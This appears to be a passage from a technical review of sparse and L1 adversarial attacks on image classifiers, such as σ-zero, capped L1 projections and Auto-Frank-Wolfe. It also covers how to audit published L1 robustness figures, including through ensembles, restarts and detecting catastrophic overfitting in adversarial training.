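Sparse-PGD can also score whole patches instead of single pixels, which is closer to a sticker attack. One 5-by-5-pixel patch reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93.9% to 1.7%.

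### A smooth substitute for the count

PGD₀ and Sparse-PGD need a separate run for each k. The σ-zero attack looks for the smallest number of changed coordinates that fools the network, so a single run covers every limit. It replaces the count, which has no useful gradient, with

    Σ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ)   where σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, and a change of 0.02 adds 0.29. The slope is about 20 at 0.02 but only 0.016 at 0.5. Minimizing the sum therefore pushes small changes towards zero but barely affects large ones, whereas an L1 penalty pushes both towards zero equally strongly.

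The attack minimizes this sum, divided by d, plus a loss that is positive while the network is right and zero once it is wrong:

    g = gradient of the loss plus the smooth count divided by d
    δ = clip(x + δ − η · g/‖g‖∞, 0, 1) − x
    δᵢ = 0 wherever |δᵢ| < τ
    τ = τ + 0.01 · η if the network is wrong, τ − 0.01 · η otherwise

While the network misclassifies the image, only the smooth approximation of the number of changed pixels contributes to the gradient. The attack therefore alternates between causing a misclassification and reducing the number of changed pixels. It keeps the successful perturbation that changes the fewest pixels.

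The threshold τ starts at 0.3 and the step size η at 1, so the first round keeps only coordinates that have room to move by 0.3 and whose slope is at least 30% of the steepest one. With Gaussian gradient entries, about 800 of the 3,072 coordinates are steep enough. Later, a coordinate at zero can become nonzero only if one step moves it by at least τ. No coordinate moves by more than η per step, so this generally becomes harder as η shrinks towards zero.

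The attack needs the threshold to keep the number of changed coordinates small. Cinà and colleagues report that on one CIFAR-10 network the full attack changed a median of 32 coordinates, compared with 3,070 when it used the smooth count without a threshold. Adjusting the threshold τ matters much less, since the median was still 32 with τ fixed. Removing the gradient normalization raised the median to 65.

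The paper also compares σ-zero with attacks that use a fixed limit. The table shows robust accuracy at a limit of 24 coordinates after 1,000 iterations, or 2,000 for Sparse-RS, which needs no backward passes. The paper's success rates include images the network already misclassifies, so robust accuracy is 100% minus the success rate.

| Training of the CIFAR-10 network | PGD₀ | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | σ-zero |
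|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 61.8% | 33.6% | 33.7% | 27.5% | 22.9% |
| L2 | 67.6% | 41.1% | 35.2% | 40.8% | 24.9% |
| L1, with L1-APGD | 77.0% | 68.2% | 63.8% | 69.1% | 61.3% |
| L1, with a later method | 65.7% | 49.6% | 44.1% | 50.7% | 44.3% |

Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero outperformed the other attacks in 17 of 18 configurations, but their detailed results are closer than this count suggests. With a limit of 24 coordinates, it was the strongest attack on six of the ten CIFAR-10 networks and less than one percentage point behind on the other four. Its lead was clearer on ImageNet, where, with a limit of 100 coordinates, its success rate across four networks averaged 9.6 points above that of the next best attack.

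The comparison limits the number of changed coordinates, but Sparse-PGD was designed to limit the number of changed pixels, so the ranking may be different under a pixel limit. More recently, *USAD* (2026) tested a detector of attacked images against Sparse-PGD at limits of 10 to 100 pixels, and *SegPAR* (2026) described the attack as a remedy for PGD₀'s tendency to get stuck in local optima.

The σ-zero comparison did not include networks trained for L0 robustness, which are the networks where random search exposed the largest errors in Sparse-PGD's figures. A robustness evaluation of such networks should therefore include a black-box search, even if its gradient attack is σ-zero.

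## Capping each coordinate under an L1 budget, and norms between L1 and L2

An L1 budget limits the total change to an image but not how the attack distributes it. With a budget of 4, an attack could change four coordinates by 1 each or 510 coordinates by two grey levels each. L1 attacks tend to make large changes to few coordinates. Researchers have tested whether such large changes are necessary by capping the change to each coordinate, or by replacing L1 with a norm that penalizes large changes more heavily.

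### Adding a cap to the projection

Shirian and colleagues keep the L1 budget ε and add a cap c on every coordinate:

    ‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε   and   |δᵢ| ≤ c   and   x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d

At c = 1 the cap has no effect, because the image range rules out larger changes. If c·d is at most ε, the L1 budget has no effect. For a budget of 4 on CIFAR-10, this requires a cap below a third of a grey level.

The exact projection onto the ball and the image range needs only a tighter limit on each coordinate. With bisection, the whole operation is:

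    a = |v|
    r = the smaller of c and the room in the image range
    if the sum of min(a, r) ≤ ε:  return sign(v) · min(a, r)
    low = 0;  high = largest entry of a
    repeat 32 times:
        λ = (low + high)/2
        if the sum of max(0, min(a − λ, r)) > ε:  low = λ
        otherwise:  high = λ
    return sign(v) · max(0, min(a − high, r))

After 32 halvings, the remaining interval for λ is usually narrower than 32-bit arithmetic can resolve.

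With x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a budget of 0.8, a cap of 0.3 and the proposed perturbation (0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the first coordinate can rise by only 0.1, and the cap limits the second to 0.3. The joint projection has λ = 0.05.

| Method | Perturbation | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Exact projection without the cap | (0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.8 |
| The same, then clipped to the cap | (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.7 |
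| Joint projection | (0.1, 0.3, 0.25, 0.15) | 0.8 |

Clipping afterwards throws away the 0.1 that the second coordinate can't use. The joint projection gives it to the third and fourth.

Shirian and colleagues ran three checks that work for any implementation. The result must satisfy all three limits, a perturbation that already satisfies them must come back unchanged, and at c = 1 the output must match the projection without a cap.

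### An attack that adapts its radius

The experiments use L1-APGD, SLIDE and a third attack called fast minimum-norm (FMN). Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, designed FMN to find the smallest perturbation that causes a wrong label. Each round sets a new radius before it moves the image:

    no success so far:              ε = ‖δ‖₁ + margin/‖g‖∞
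    success earlier but not now:    ε = ε · (1 + γ)
    success now:                    ε = min(ε · (1 − γ), smallest successful norm)

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and g is its gradient. The first rule uses the dual norm to estimate the distance to a wrong label. If the margin is 2 and the steepest slope is 0.5, an L1 change of about 4 should be enough. The factor γ shrinks during the run, so the radius settles near the smallest value that works. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes the same loop with an infinite starting radius, so the first steps have no norm limit.

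FMN divides the gradient by its L2 length whatever norm limits the perturbation. Under L1, it then projects onto the ball and clips to the image range, so it shares the dense step and inexact projection of simpler L1 attacks. Its advantage is that one run gives a success rate for every budget, because each image ends up with a smallest successful norm.

### How much success remains under a cap

Shirian and colleagues attacked six undefended networks with each of the three attacks, which makes 18 settings. The budget was 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet. They ran every attack for 100 steps, once without a cap and once at each cap of 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 grey levels. For each setting, they picked the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped success rate. The table gives that cap in grey levels, followed by the success rates without and with it.

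| Network | L1-APGD | SLIDE | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16: 96.0% → 92.7% | 32: 90.8% → 88.6% | 16: 96.0% → 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8: 96.9% → 93.0% | 32: 89.3% → 88.1% | 16: 96.4% → 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8: 97.5% → 93.9% | 32: 93.3% → 91.8% | 8: 96.2% → 92.4% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 2: 97.4% → 98.3% | 8: 91.4% → 87.3% | 2: 92.2% → 89.9% |
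| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4: 89.0% → 85.0% | 8: 86.3% → 83.4% | 8: 89.7% → 88.8% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4: 63.5% → 67.3% | 8: 71.1% → 68.3% | 16: 76.0% → 74.0% |

The capped attacks kept a median of 97% of the uncapped success. The selection rule guarantees at least 95%, so the cap sizes are more informative. No cap exceeds 32 grey levels, and the median is 8. Raising the threshold to 99% increases the median cap to 32 and the largest to 64. The higher of two budgets allowed a tighter cap in 10 of the 18 settings and never required a looser one.

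The largest change to any coordinate fell by a median of 80%. Shirian and colleagues also found that the effective number of changed coordinates, (‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂)², nearly tripled.

A capped attack might look less concentrated only because it uses less of the budget. To rule this out, the uncapped versions of L1-APGD and SLIDE were run on each image where the capped version had succeeded, with a budget equal to the L1 norm of the capped perturbation. For L1-APGD on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the median largest change was 0.063 with the cap and 0.306 without it, and the effective number of coordinates was 90 with the cap and 37 without it. The uncapped attack succeeded on 99.3% of these images, so for most of them a concentrated perturbation and a more spread-out one of the same L1 norm both work.

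On undefended networks, then, these attacks do not depend on large changes to a few coordinates. However, SLIDE and FMN used their own projections without the cap and the exact projection with it, so some of the success they kept may come from the better projection.

Adversarially trained networks varied more. On a network that Croce and Hein trained against L1 attacks, L1-APGD kept 95% of its success at a cap of 32. On one that Maini and colleagues trained against L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks together, L1-APGD and SLIDE both needed a cap of 64 to do so. On two transformers with L-infinity training, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, L1-APGD kept less than 95% of its success at every cap. This makes sense if L-infinity training leaves networks vulnerable to large changes in single coordinates. With the usual training radius of 8/255, a cap of 8 grey levels keeps every perturbation inside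 the L-infinity ball used in training.

SLIDE kept its success on the same ImageNet transformer even at a cap of 4, but without a cap it fooled only 44 of 731 images, compared with 152 for L1-APGD. Losing three of those 44 would break the 95% rule. An attack can seem insensitive to a cap if it rarely finds the effective concentrated perturbations that the cap removes.

### Clipping a finished perturbation

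Shirian and colleagues found that enforcing the cap in every round succeeded far more often than the simpler method of running an ordinary L1 attack and clipping its result to the cap. They tested both methods on 4,750 CIFAR-10 images with an L1 budget of 4 and a cap of 16 grey levels. With clipping only at the end, L1-APGD succeeded on 46.7% of the images and FMN on 3.8%. Enforcing the cap in every round raised these rates by 45 and 88 percentage points, respectively.

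Clipping removes a large part of a concentrated perturbation. If 37 coordinates share a budget of 4 equally, each changes by 0.108, and a cap of 16/255 leaves 58% of that. Clipping probably weakens FMN more because FMN searches for perturbations just large enough to change the label, so almost any reduction restores the correct one. L1-APGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so its perturbations can shrink somewhat before the correct label returns.

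### Higher success in a smaller set

In some settings the cap raised the success rate. On the ImageNet vision transformer ViT-B/16, L1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of the images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32 grey levels. Every capped perturbation also satisfies the uncapped limits, so a perfect uncapped attack would succeed at least as often. The uncapped run therefore missed successful perturbations within its limits, and its success rate understated the network's vulnerability by at least 15 percentage points.

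The weak reference also affects which cap is selected. With a cap of 4 grey levels, L1-APGD reached 67.25%, which is 106% of the uncapped figure but 85% of the best one. That cap would fail the 95% rule if the rule used the best figure as its reference.

More search should narrow such a gap. Shirian and colleagues tested this on another network, the ImageNet ResNet-50, with 700 images and a cap of 64 grey levels. They ran L1-APGD five times from different starting points and kept the highest-loss result for each image.

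| Attack | No cap | Cap of 64 grey levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD, one run | 88.71% | 92.71% | 4.00 points |
| L1-APGD, best of three runs | 91.71% | 94.00% | 2.29 points |
| L1-APGD, best of five runs | 92.43% | 94.43% | 2.00 points |
| FMN, one run of 500 steps | 90.29% | 95.00% | 4.71 points |

After five runs, both versions of L1-APGD had succeeded on 643 images, only the capped version on 18, only the uncapped version on 4, and neither on 35. The uncapped search missed valid attacks on the 18 images. Counting them raises the success rate under the uncapped limits from 92.43%, the rate for the uncapped runs alone, to 95.0%. A capped run can therefore serve as an extra attack in an ordinary L1 evaluation.

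The audit doesn't show why the cap helps. The cap may help by preventing the attack from committing its budget to a few coordinates too early, when the gradient doesn't yet reliably predict the effect of large moves.

The main result held with extra computation on the one network Shirian and colleagues checked, a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. With five runs, L1-APGD's success rate rose from 95.6% to 98.1% without a cap and from 91.8% to 93.9% with a cap of 16 grey levels, so the capped attack still kept 95.8% of the uncapped success.

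### Guiding the budget with an importance map

Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, ask where a capped attack should use its budget. They limit the average change per coordinate to four grey levels, which on CIFAR-10 gives a total L1 budget of 48.2, about four times the usual 12. Each pixel has its own cap, drawn at random around 12 grey levels and shared by its three channels. An attack that uses the whole budget must change about a third of all coordinates, so its perturbation is far from sparse.

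Their method computes an importance value Mᵢ for every pixel from the gradient of the correct class's score at the original image. It averages the gradient magnitudes over the channels, trims extreme values and scales the map to a mean of 1. The attack then maximizes

    loss + (β/B) · Σ (Mᵢ − 1) · √(δᵢ² + τ²)

where B is the total budget and β sets the strength of the guidance. The square root is a smooth version of |δᵢ|. The added term rewards changes to pixels of above-average importance and penalizes changes to the others. An evenly spread perturbation gets no reward, because the values of Mᵢ − 1 sum to zero.

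In each round, the guided attack adds the new gradient to a running sum of earlier ones and takes a sign step. It then clips to the per-coordinate caps, clips to the image range and projects onto the L1 ball. On ten adversarially trained networks, it beat the strongest of three comparison attacks by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points. It put 19% to 30% of its total change on the most important tenth of the pixels, compared with about 11% for the comparison attacks.

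Tests with altered maps separate two effects. The figures are success rates on one network per dataset:

| Guidance | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Map without subtracting 1 | 3.9% | 13.7% | 20.4% |
| Randomly shuffled map | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Reversed map | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| Importance map | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

Even a random map helps, probably because the L1 projection largely cancels a plain sign step once the budget is used up. The added term can reverse the step on pixels with low Mᵢ, which frees budget for other pixels. The true map gives roughly two to three times the random map's gain. Too much guidance can lower the success rate. On CIFAR-10, it peaked at 20.6% with β = 0.35 and fell to 14.7% with β = 1.

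The guided attack's advantage does not extend to comparisons with attacks designed for L1. Shirian and Vadaei adapted L1-APGD to the same limits and compared the two attacks on three networks. L1-APGD succeeded on 32.6%, 49.2% and 69.0% of the images, while the guided attack succeeded on 18.0%, 32.5% and 36.0%.

In their tests, replacing the three separate operations with the exact joint projection changed success by at most 0.4 points. The small difference is plausible because the attack clips before the L1 projection and takes short steps. The order of projection could still matter with steps as long as those of L1-APGD.

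### Frank-Wolfe steps for p between 1 and 2

With a cap of c on each coordinate, all changes below c count toward the L1 norm at the same rate. A p-norm with p above 1 instead raises each change to the power p before summing, so each further change to the same coordinate adds more to the sum. Changing one coordinate by 1 and changing 100 coordinates by 0.01 both have an L1 norm of 1. At p = 1.5, the first still has norm 1, but the second has norm 0.22.

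Projection is harder for norms between L1 and L2. For each trial value of a multiplier μ, each coordinate's projected magnitude w must solve w + pμw^(p−1) = a, where a is its magnitude before projection. This equation has no simple solution formula for general p. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) avoids projection by using Auto-Frank-Wolfe. Each round moves the perturbation a fraction γ of the way towards s, the feasible perturbation that maximizes the linear approximation of the loss.

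Earlier Frank-Wolfe attacks computed s for the norm ball alone and then clipped it to the image range. Auto-Frank-Wolfe includes the range when it computes s, so the magnitude of sᵢ is the smaller of the coordinate's room within that range and (|gᵢ|/(pμ))^(1/(p−1)), where μ is set by the norm limit. The exponent is 1 at p = 2, 2 at p = 1.5 and 10 at p = 1.1, so code that omits it is correct only at p = 2.

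For the gradient (0.6, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1), x = (0.9, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5), p = 1.5 and a radius of 0.3, the results are:

| Method | Point s | Gain in the linear approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Norm ball alone, then clip | (0.100, −0.068, 0.030, 0.008) | 0.087 |
| Ball and image range together, exponent missing | (0.100, −0.180, 0.120, 0.060) | 0.144 |
| Ball and image range together | (0.100, −0.215, 0.095, 0.024) | 0.146 |

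Clipping afterwards loses 40% of the gain because most of the norm limit goes to the first coordinate, where clipping prevents it from being used. Omitting the exponent makes little difference in this example, but the error grows as p approaches 1.

The step fraction γ in round t is M/(2 + √t). The attack adjusts M during the run and keeps it at 2 or below. With M = 2, it moves two thirds of the way to s in round 1, half of the way in round 4 and a sixth in round 100. A fraction that shrinks as 1/(1 + t) would be about 1% in round 100. Tramèr and Boneh had suspected that such a fast decay gave the first moves too much weight. Without retuning, Auto-Frank-Wolfe matched or beat fixed and faster-decaying fractions in tests with 25, 75 and 125 rounds.

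Boreiko and colleagues wanted to show users which changes would make a robust classifier choose another class, rather than to measure robustness. They chose p = 1.5 because L1 changes turned single pixels into unnatural colours and L2 changes spread into the background. In a study, 18 machine-learning researchers judged the changed images realistic in 38.2% of cases at p = 1.5, 33.8% under L2 and 23.5% under L1.

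### Choosing p by sparsity and smoothness

Duhme and colleagues varied p from 1 to 2 across nine network architectures and four image datasets, with ordinary and adversarial training. Because equal radii are not comparable across norms, they chose the radius for each network, dataset and p that cut accuracy to a third of its clean value. A network with 90% clean accuracy would fall to 30% at every p. Since this makes all the attacks equally successful by design, the study cannot show which p gives the strongest attack.

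It compares the form of the perturbations instead. One of the two sparsity measures, the Hoyer measure, is

    (√d − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√d − 1)

It is 0 when all coordinates change equally and 1 when only one changes. Squaring the ratio in it gives the effective number of coordinates that Shirian and colleagues report. On CIFAR-10, effective numbers of 37 and 90 correspond to values of 0.91 and 0.84. The three smoothness measures compare the perturbation with a blurred copy, with a copy that lacks high frequencies, and with a local linear approximation.

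Duhme and colleagues scale each measure to run from 0 to 1 and select the p that maximizes the lowest score. They recommend values of p from 1.3 to 1.5. The selected values clustered around 1.3 for convolutional networks. For transformers, they varied more but were mostly between 1.4 and 1.5.

The selection rule favours intermediate values of p. As p rises, smoothness generally increases and sparsity decreases, so after scaling, each end of the range scores close to 0 on at least one measure. The location of the best value is informative, but the finding that neither L1 nor L2 is best follows largely from the rule. The smoothness measures also worsen in proportion to a perturbation's size, so they reflect its size as well as its form.

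Duhme and colleagues used L1-APGD at p = 1 and Auto-Frank-Wolfe from p = 1.01 upwards, so the results at p = 1 need to be interpreted separately and with caution. Both sparsity and smoothness jump between these two values, although the norms are almost the same. The paper is also inconsistent about which attack produces sparser perturbations.

After adversarial training, attacks with p near 1 changed almost the whole image, and Duhme and colleagues conclude that such training protects particularly well against sparse attacks. On the L-infinity-trained transformers, however, every cap lowered L1-APGD's success. Both results can hold because a count of changed pixels includes changes of any size, so a perturbation can touch nearly every pixel and still depend on a few large changes. The training also differed, as Duhme and colleagues used attacks with p drawn at random between 1 and 2.

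## Checking an L1 robustness result

A stronger attack might lower a published L1 robust accuracy, so checking the figure means attacking the network again. The first checks take the least computation, need only the attacked images, and mostly catch errors in the code. Later checks run the same attack with more computation, and the last ones replace it with attacks that search differently.

Croce and Hein re-evaluated twelve CIFAR-10 networks in 2021, using 1,000 test images and an L1 radius of 12. Five of the networks had L-infinity training, three had L2 training, and three had training against several norms at once. The twelfth was their own, trained with L1-APGD. They attacked all twelve with L1-AutoAttack, their ensemble of four attacks, which counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Five networks came with published L1 figures:

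| Network | Published | One run of SLIDE | L1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues, several norms | 55.0% | 56.1% | 51.9% |
| Maini and colleagues, average over three attacks | 54.0% | 53.8% | 46.8% |
| Maini and colleagues, one combined attack | 53.0% | 53.2% | 46.5% |
| Xu and Yang, L-infinity | 59.6% | 18.2% | 7.6% |
| Kim and colleagues, L-infinity, retrained | 81.2% | 25.1% | 15.1% |

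For the first three networks, one run of SLIDE gives an accuracy within about one percentage point of the published figure. The original evaluations were therefore roughly as strong as SLIDE, and the ensemble lowered the accuracy by another 3 to 7 points. The errors in the last two published figures are much larger, and a single SLIDE run would have revealed them.

The 81.2% needs a caveat because Croce and Hein did not test Kim and colleagues' original network, which could not be shared for privacy reasons. They trained a replacement with the published code. The replacement matched the original's robust accuracy in Kim and colleagues' own test, but not its clean accuracy. The difference between the two networks may explain some of the 66-point drop, but probably not most of it.

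With 1,000 images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points, so two evaluations on different images can differ by 3 points through chance alone. Running both attacks on the same images removes most of this noise.

### Inspecting the attacked images

An evaluator should save the attacked images as floating-point arrays and recompute their L1 norms, value ranges and predicted labels with code that is separate from the attack. Ordinary image files are unsuitable because they round every changed coordinate by up to half a grey level, which can shift the norm by up to 1.2 if an attack changes 600 coordinates.

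For an attack that should use a radius of 12 on CIFAR-10, these are the usual symptoms:

| Finding on the scale from 0 to 1 | Likely cause | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Largest norm about 3 | The radius applies to standardized inputs | Too high |
| Largest norm about 0.05 | The radius applies to values from 0 to 255 | Almost the clean accuracy |
| Norms up to 36 | Each colour channel has its own budget | Too low |
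| Norms shrink as the batch grows | The whole batch shares one budget | Too high |
| Values below 0 or above 1 | No limit to the image range | Too low |
| Norms far below 12 on images that resisted | Faulty projection, short steps or zero gradients | Too high |

A difference in radius can distort a comparison as much as a weak attack can. When Croce and Hein repeated the evaluation at a radius of 8, robust accuracy under L1-AutoAttack was 5.5 to 19.7 points higher than at 12, depending on the network. Robust accuracy measured at 2000/255, which is about 7.8, is therefore not comparable with robust accuracy measured at 12.

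Robust accuracy also has to fall as the radius grows. A radius of 1,536 is enough to turn any CIFAR-10 image uniformly grey. The network gives that grey image a single label, so at most the 10% of test images with that label can be robust at this radius. If the measured accuracy levels off well above 10%, the attack is failing.

### Budget, projection and support

On images where the attack failed, the perturbation's L1 norm should be close to the radius. Images where it succeeded are less informative, because some attacks stop at the first success or look for the smallest perturbation that works. Shirian and colleagues record the norm each attack reaches, since it can be much smaller than the nominal budget.

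If the norm is low on resistant images, printing it before and after each operation can help find the cause. If the proposed perturbation still has a norm above the limit of 12 after clipping to the image range, but the projected one has a norm of 9, the projection is leaving part of the budget unused, as project-then-clip does. If the proposed perturbation never reaches 12, the steps are too short or too few. If the perturbation does not change between rounds, the gradient may be zero, or the attack may keep choosing a coordinate that cannot move.

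Using the full L1 budget is only weak evidence that an attack worked. An attack that starts at a random point on the surface of the ball has a norm of 12 before its first step, and it keeps that norm even if every later step fails. Comparing the final loss with the loss at the random start reveals this failure.

If an attack updates a fixed number of coordinates per step, the evaluator should rerun it with about a third as many and with about three times as many. If accuracy clearly falls, the original setting was poor. If it doesn't, the attack may still be weak. On an L2-trained network by Augustin and colleagues, SLIDE left 48.8% accuracy with its default of 31 coordinates, compared with 53.0% for 9 and 59.3% for 92. The default did best of the three, but one run of L1-APGD on the same network left only 37.1%.

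### More steps and more restarts

An attack that has converged should gain little from extra computation. ALMA, a gradient attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, failed this check in Croce and Hein's tests. On an L2-trained network by Rice and colleagues, the network's accuracy under attack was 45.2% after 100 iterations and 32.4% after 1,000. Stopping at 100 would have overstated accuracy under ALMA by almost 13 points. The ensemble reduced accuracy further, to 24.0%.

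Longer runs and more restarts help an attack in different ways, so both need testing. For another attack, B&B, Croce and Hein found that ten runs of 100 iterations gave much better results than the default single run of 1,000. The evaluator has to combine the runs image by image, counting the attack on an image as successful if any run succeeds, because taking the lowest accuracy of any single run loses most of the benefit of restarts.

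Convergence across restarts can also be misleading. On the four networks whose training included L1 perturbations, ten runs of SLIDE lowered accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.5 points compared with one run, so SLIDE had converged by the usual standard. Accuracy under L1-AutoAttack was still 3.2 to 5.6 points lower on these networks. Restarting the same attack repeats its weaknesses. In the 2026 audit by Shirian and colleagues, even L1-APGD missed valid perturbations after five runs.

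### Attacks that search in other ways

The attacks that Croce and Hein used for comparison differ from projected gradient steps in how they search:

- EAD, the elastic-net attack, minimizes a weighted sum of a misclassification loss, the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm of the perturbation. A binary search sets the weight of the loss.
- ALMA, short for augmented Lagrangian method for adversarial attacks, minimizes the norm while a penalty punishes the correct label, and adjusts the weight of the penalty as it goes.
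- B&B, named after Brendel and Bethge, starts from an image that the network already misclassifies. It follows the boundary between right and wrong labels towards the original image.
- FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, approximates that boundary by a plane and moves to a nearby point on the plane within the image range. It then repeats this from the new point.
- Square Attack, the black-box search over random square patches, needs only the network's scores.
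- The Pointwise Attack also works without gradients. It resets coordinates of a misclassified image to their original values as long as the label stays wrong.

Several of these attacks look for the smallest successful perturbation instead of working within a fixed radius. To compare them at radius 12, the evaluator counts a success only if the perturbation's L1 norm is at most 12.

L1-AutoAttack combines two versions of L1-APGD with FAB and Square Attack. One version raises the cross-entropy, and the other targets particular wrong classes with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. Each version gets five runs of 100 iterations, FAB gets nine, and Square Attack gets 5,000 queries. An image that resists every attack requires about 9,250 forward and backward passes, more than half of them for Square Attack.

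The next table shows the robust accuracy of six of the twelve networks under the larger budgets. SLIDE and B&B each had ten runs of 100 iterations, ALMA had 1,000 iterations, and EAD had 1,000 for each of its nine search steps.

| Network | EAD | ALMA | SLIDE | B&B | L1-APGD, both losses | L1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein, L1 | 63.3% | 61.4% | 65.9% | 59.9% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
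| Maini and colleagues, average | 50.0% | 49.7% | 52.3% | 49.0% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Augustin and colleagues, L2 | 46.0% | 42.9% | 41.5% | 32.9% | 31.1% | 31.0% |
| Rice and colleagues, L2 | 33.9% | 32.4% | 28.1% | 24.2% | 24.2% | 24.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues, L-infinity | 26.2% | 13.6% | 13.6% | 10.4% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Xiao and colleagues, L-infinity | 34.4% | 75.0% | 22.5% | 59.3% | 27.2% | 16.9% |

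The gap between SLIDE and the ensemble ranges from 3.2 to 10.5 points across the twelve networks. It is widest on the network by Augustin and colleagues, where SLIDE gives 41.5% and the ensemble gives 31.0%. EAD, ALMA and B&B also each overstate robustness by more than ten points on at least one network, so none of these attacks is reliable on its own.

Part of the ensemble's strength comes from using two losses. On the network by Augustin and colleagues, five runs with the cross-entropy loss left 34.7% accuracy, five runs with the targeted loss left 34.5%, and all ten together left 31.1%. Of the 1,000 images, 36 survived the first loss but not the second, and 34 did the reverse. Two attacks can therefore leave nearly the same accuracy while failing on different images, and only a per-image comparison shows this.

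L1-AutoAttack was not always the strongest attack. On the L1-trained network, B&B lowered accuracy to 59.9%, against 60.3% for L1-AutoAttack. Croce and Hein also combined EAD, ALMA, SLIDE, B&B and the Pointwise Attack by taking the worst case for each image. With more than twice L1-AutoAttack's budget, this combination beat it on four of the twelve networks, by 0.1 to 0.7 points. L1-AutoAttack won on seven and tied on one. At a radius of 8, the combination never beat it.

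For the L1-trained network, the worst case was 59.7%. Croce and Hein suspect that the network had overfitted slightly to L1-APGD, the attack used in its training. This is a good reason to include at least one attack that the defender did not train with. B&B is a natural choice, but it is slow. It took 3,612 seconds to run 100 iterations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, compared with 254 seconds for L1-APGD.

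### A network with obstructed gradients

The network by Xiao and colleagues needs separate treatment. In each layer, it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the scores jump and the gradient says little about what happens a short distance away. Clean accuracy is 79.4%. The attacks disagree wildly about how much of it is robust:

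| Attack | Small budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| FAB | 78.9% | 78.6% |
| ALMA | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| B&B | 72.6% | 59.3% |
| EAD | 44.9% | 34.4% |
| L1-APGD, cross-entropy | 41.4% | 32.2% |
| SLIDE | 33.3% | 22.5% |
| Square Attack | 20.2% | not run |

The full ensemble reduced robust accuracy to 16.9%. An evaluator who used only ALMA would have reported 75.0% and concluded that running it ten times longer makes no difference.

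Square Attack's result is the clearest warning. An attack that uses gradients has far more information than one that sees only scores, so it should reduce accuracy more on an ordinary network. One run of L1-APGD left 8 to 23 points less accuracy than Square Attack did on the other eleven networks, but 21 points more on this one.

A second warning sign is that ten runs of SLIDE lowered accuracy by 10.8 points compared with one, a larger drop than on any other network. This suggests that success depended heavily on where each run began. Even Square Attack, the best single attack here, missed some vulnerable inputs, since the ensemble lowered accuracy by another 3.3 points.

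FAB and Square Attack together lowered the robust accuracy measured with L1-APGD from 27.2% to 16.9% on the network by Xiao and colleagues. On the other eleven networks, they lowered it by at most 0.3 points and look like wasted computation. An evaluator cannot know in advance whether they will make a large difference on a given network.

### Adversarial training that fails

Weak L1 attacks are more harmful in training than in testing, since a network can learn to resist the attack without becoming robust. When Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with L1 attacks alone, its robust accuracy at radius 12 was below 8%. Liu and colleagues reported a similar result in 2020. Their L1-trained network was less than half as accurate under B&B as under the PGD attack used in training.

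Croce and Hein observed such a failure during training. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step SLIDE, moving the usual 31 coordinates per step, and tested it throughout with SLIDE and with 100 iterations of L1-APGD. At first it resisted both attacks. Around training step 4,000, its accuracy under L1-APGD dropped close to zero, while its accuracy under ten-step SLIDE remained high. The same happened on training and test images, so testing on held-out images does not reveal the failure if the tester uses the training attack.

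This is catastrophic overfitting, which researchers know mainly from training with one-step L-infinity attacks. Under L1 it occurred with a ten-step attack. The final training curves look healthy despite the overfitting, so the obvious precaution is to run a different, stronger attack on a few hundred images after every epoch.

Several changes to the training attack prevent or reduce the problem:

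| Training attack | Coordinates per step | Outcome on CIFAR-10 at radius 12 |
|---|---|---|
| SLIDE, 10 steps | 31 | Near 0% under L1-APGD |
| SLIDE, 10 steps | 154 | About 50%, no collapse |
| L1-APGD, 10 steps | 154 at first, then adaptive | 59.7% in the worst case over five attacks |

Tramèr and Boneh's 2019 remedies were to use a random number of coordinates and to take 20 steps instead of ten. There is no comparable figure for these remedies because none of the twelve networks in the 2021 comparison was trained with their method. The extra steps also double the computation needed to generate the training images.

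Moving more coordinates stopped the collapse but left the network about ten points less robust than training with L1-APGD did. Croce and Hein attribute this to the weaker attack, since SLIDE with denser steps usually finds lower losses. The comparison is loose because the two networks may have trained for different lengths of time. The final L1-APGD network trained for 100 epochs and the plots of the collapse cover 30, but Croce and Hein do not give the length of the denser SLIDE run.

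### Sparse perturbations as the cause of the collapse

As a possible explanation, Croce and Hein hypothesize that standard L1 attacks produce perturbations that all change a similar number of coordinates, so training never covers the rest of the feasible set. L1-APGD varies that number from image to image and would therefore cover more of the set.

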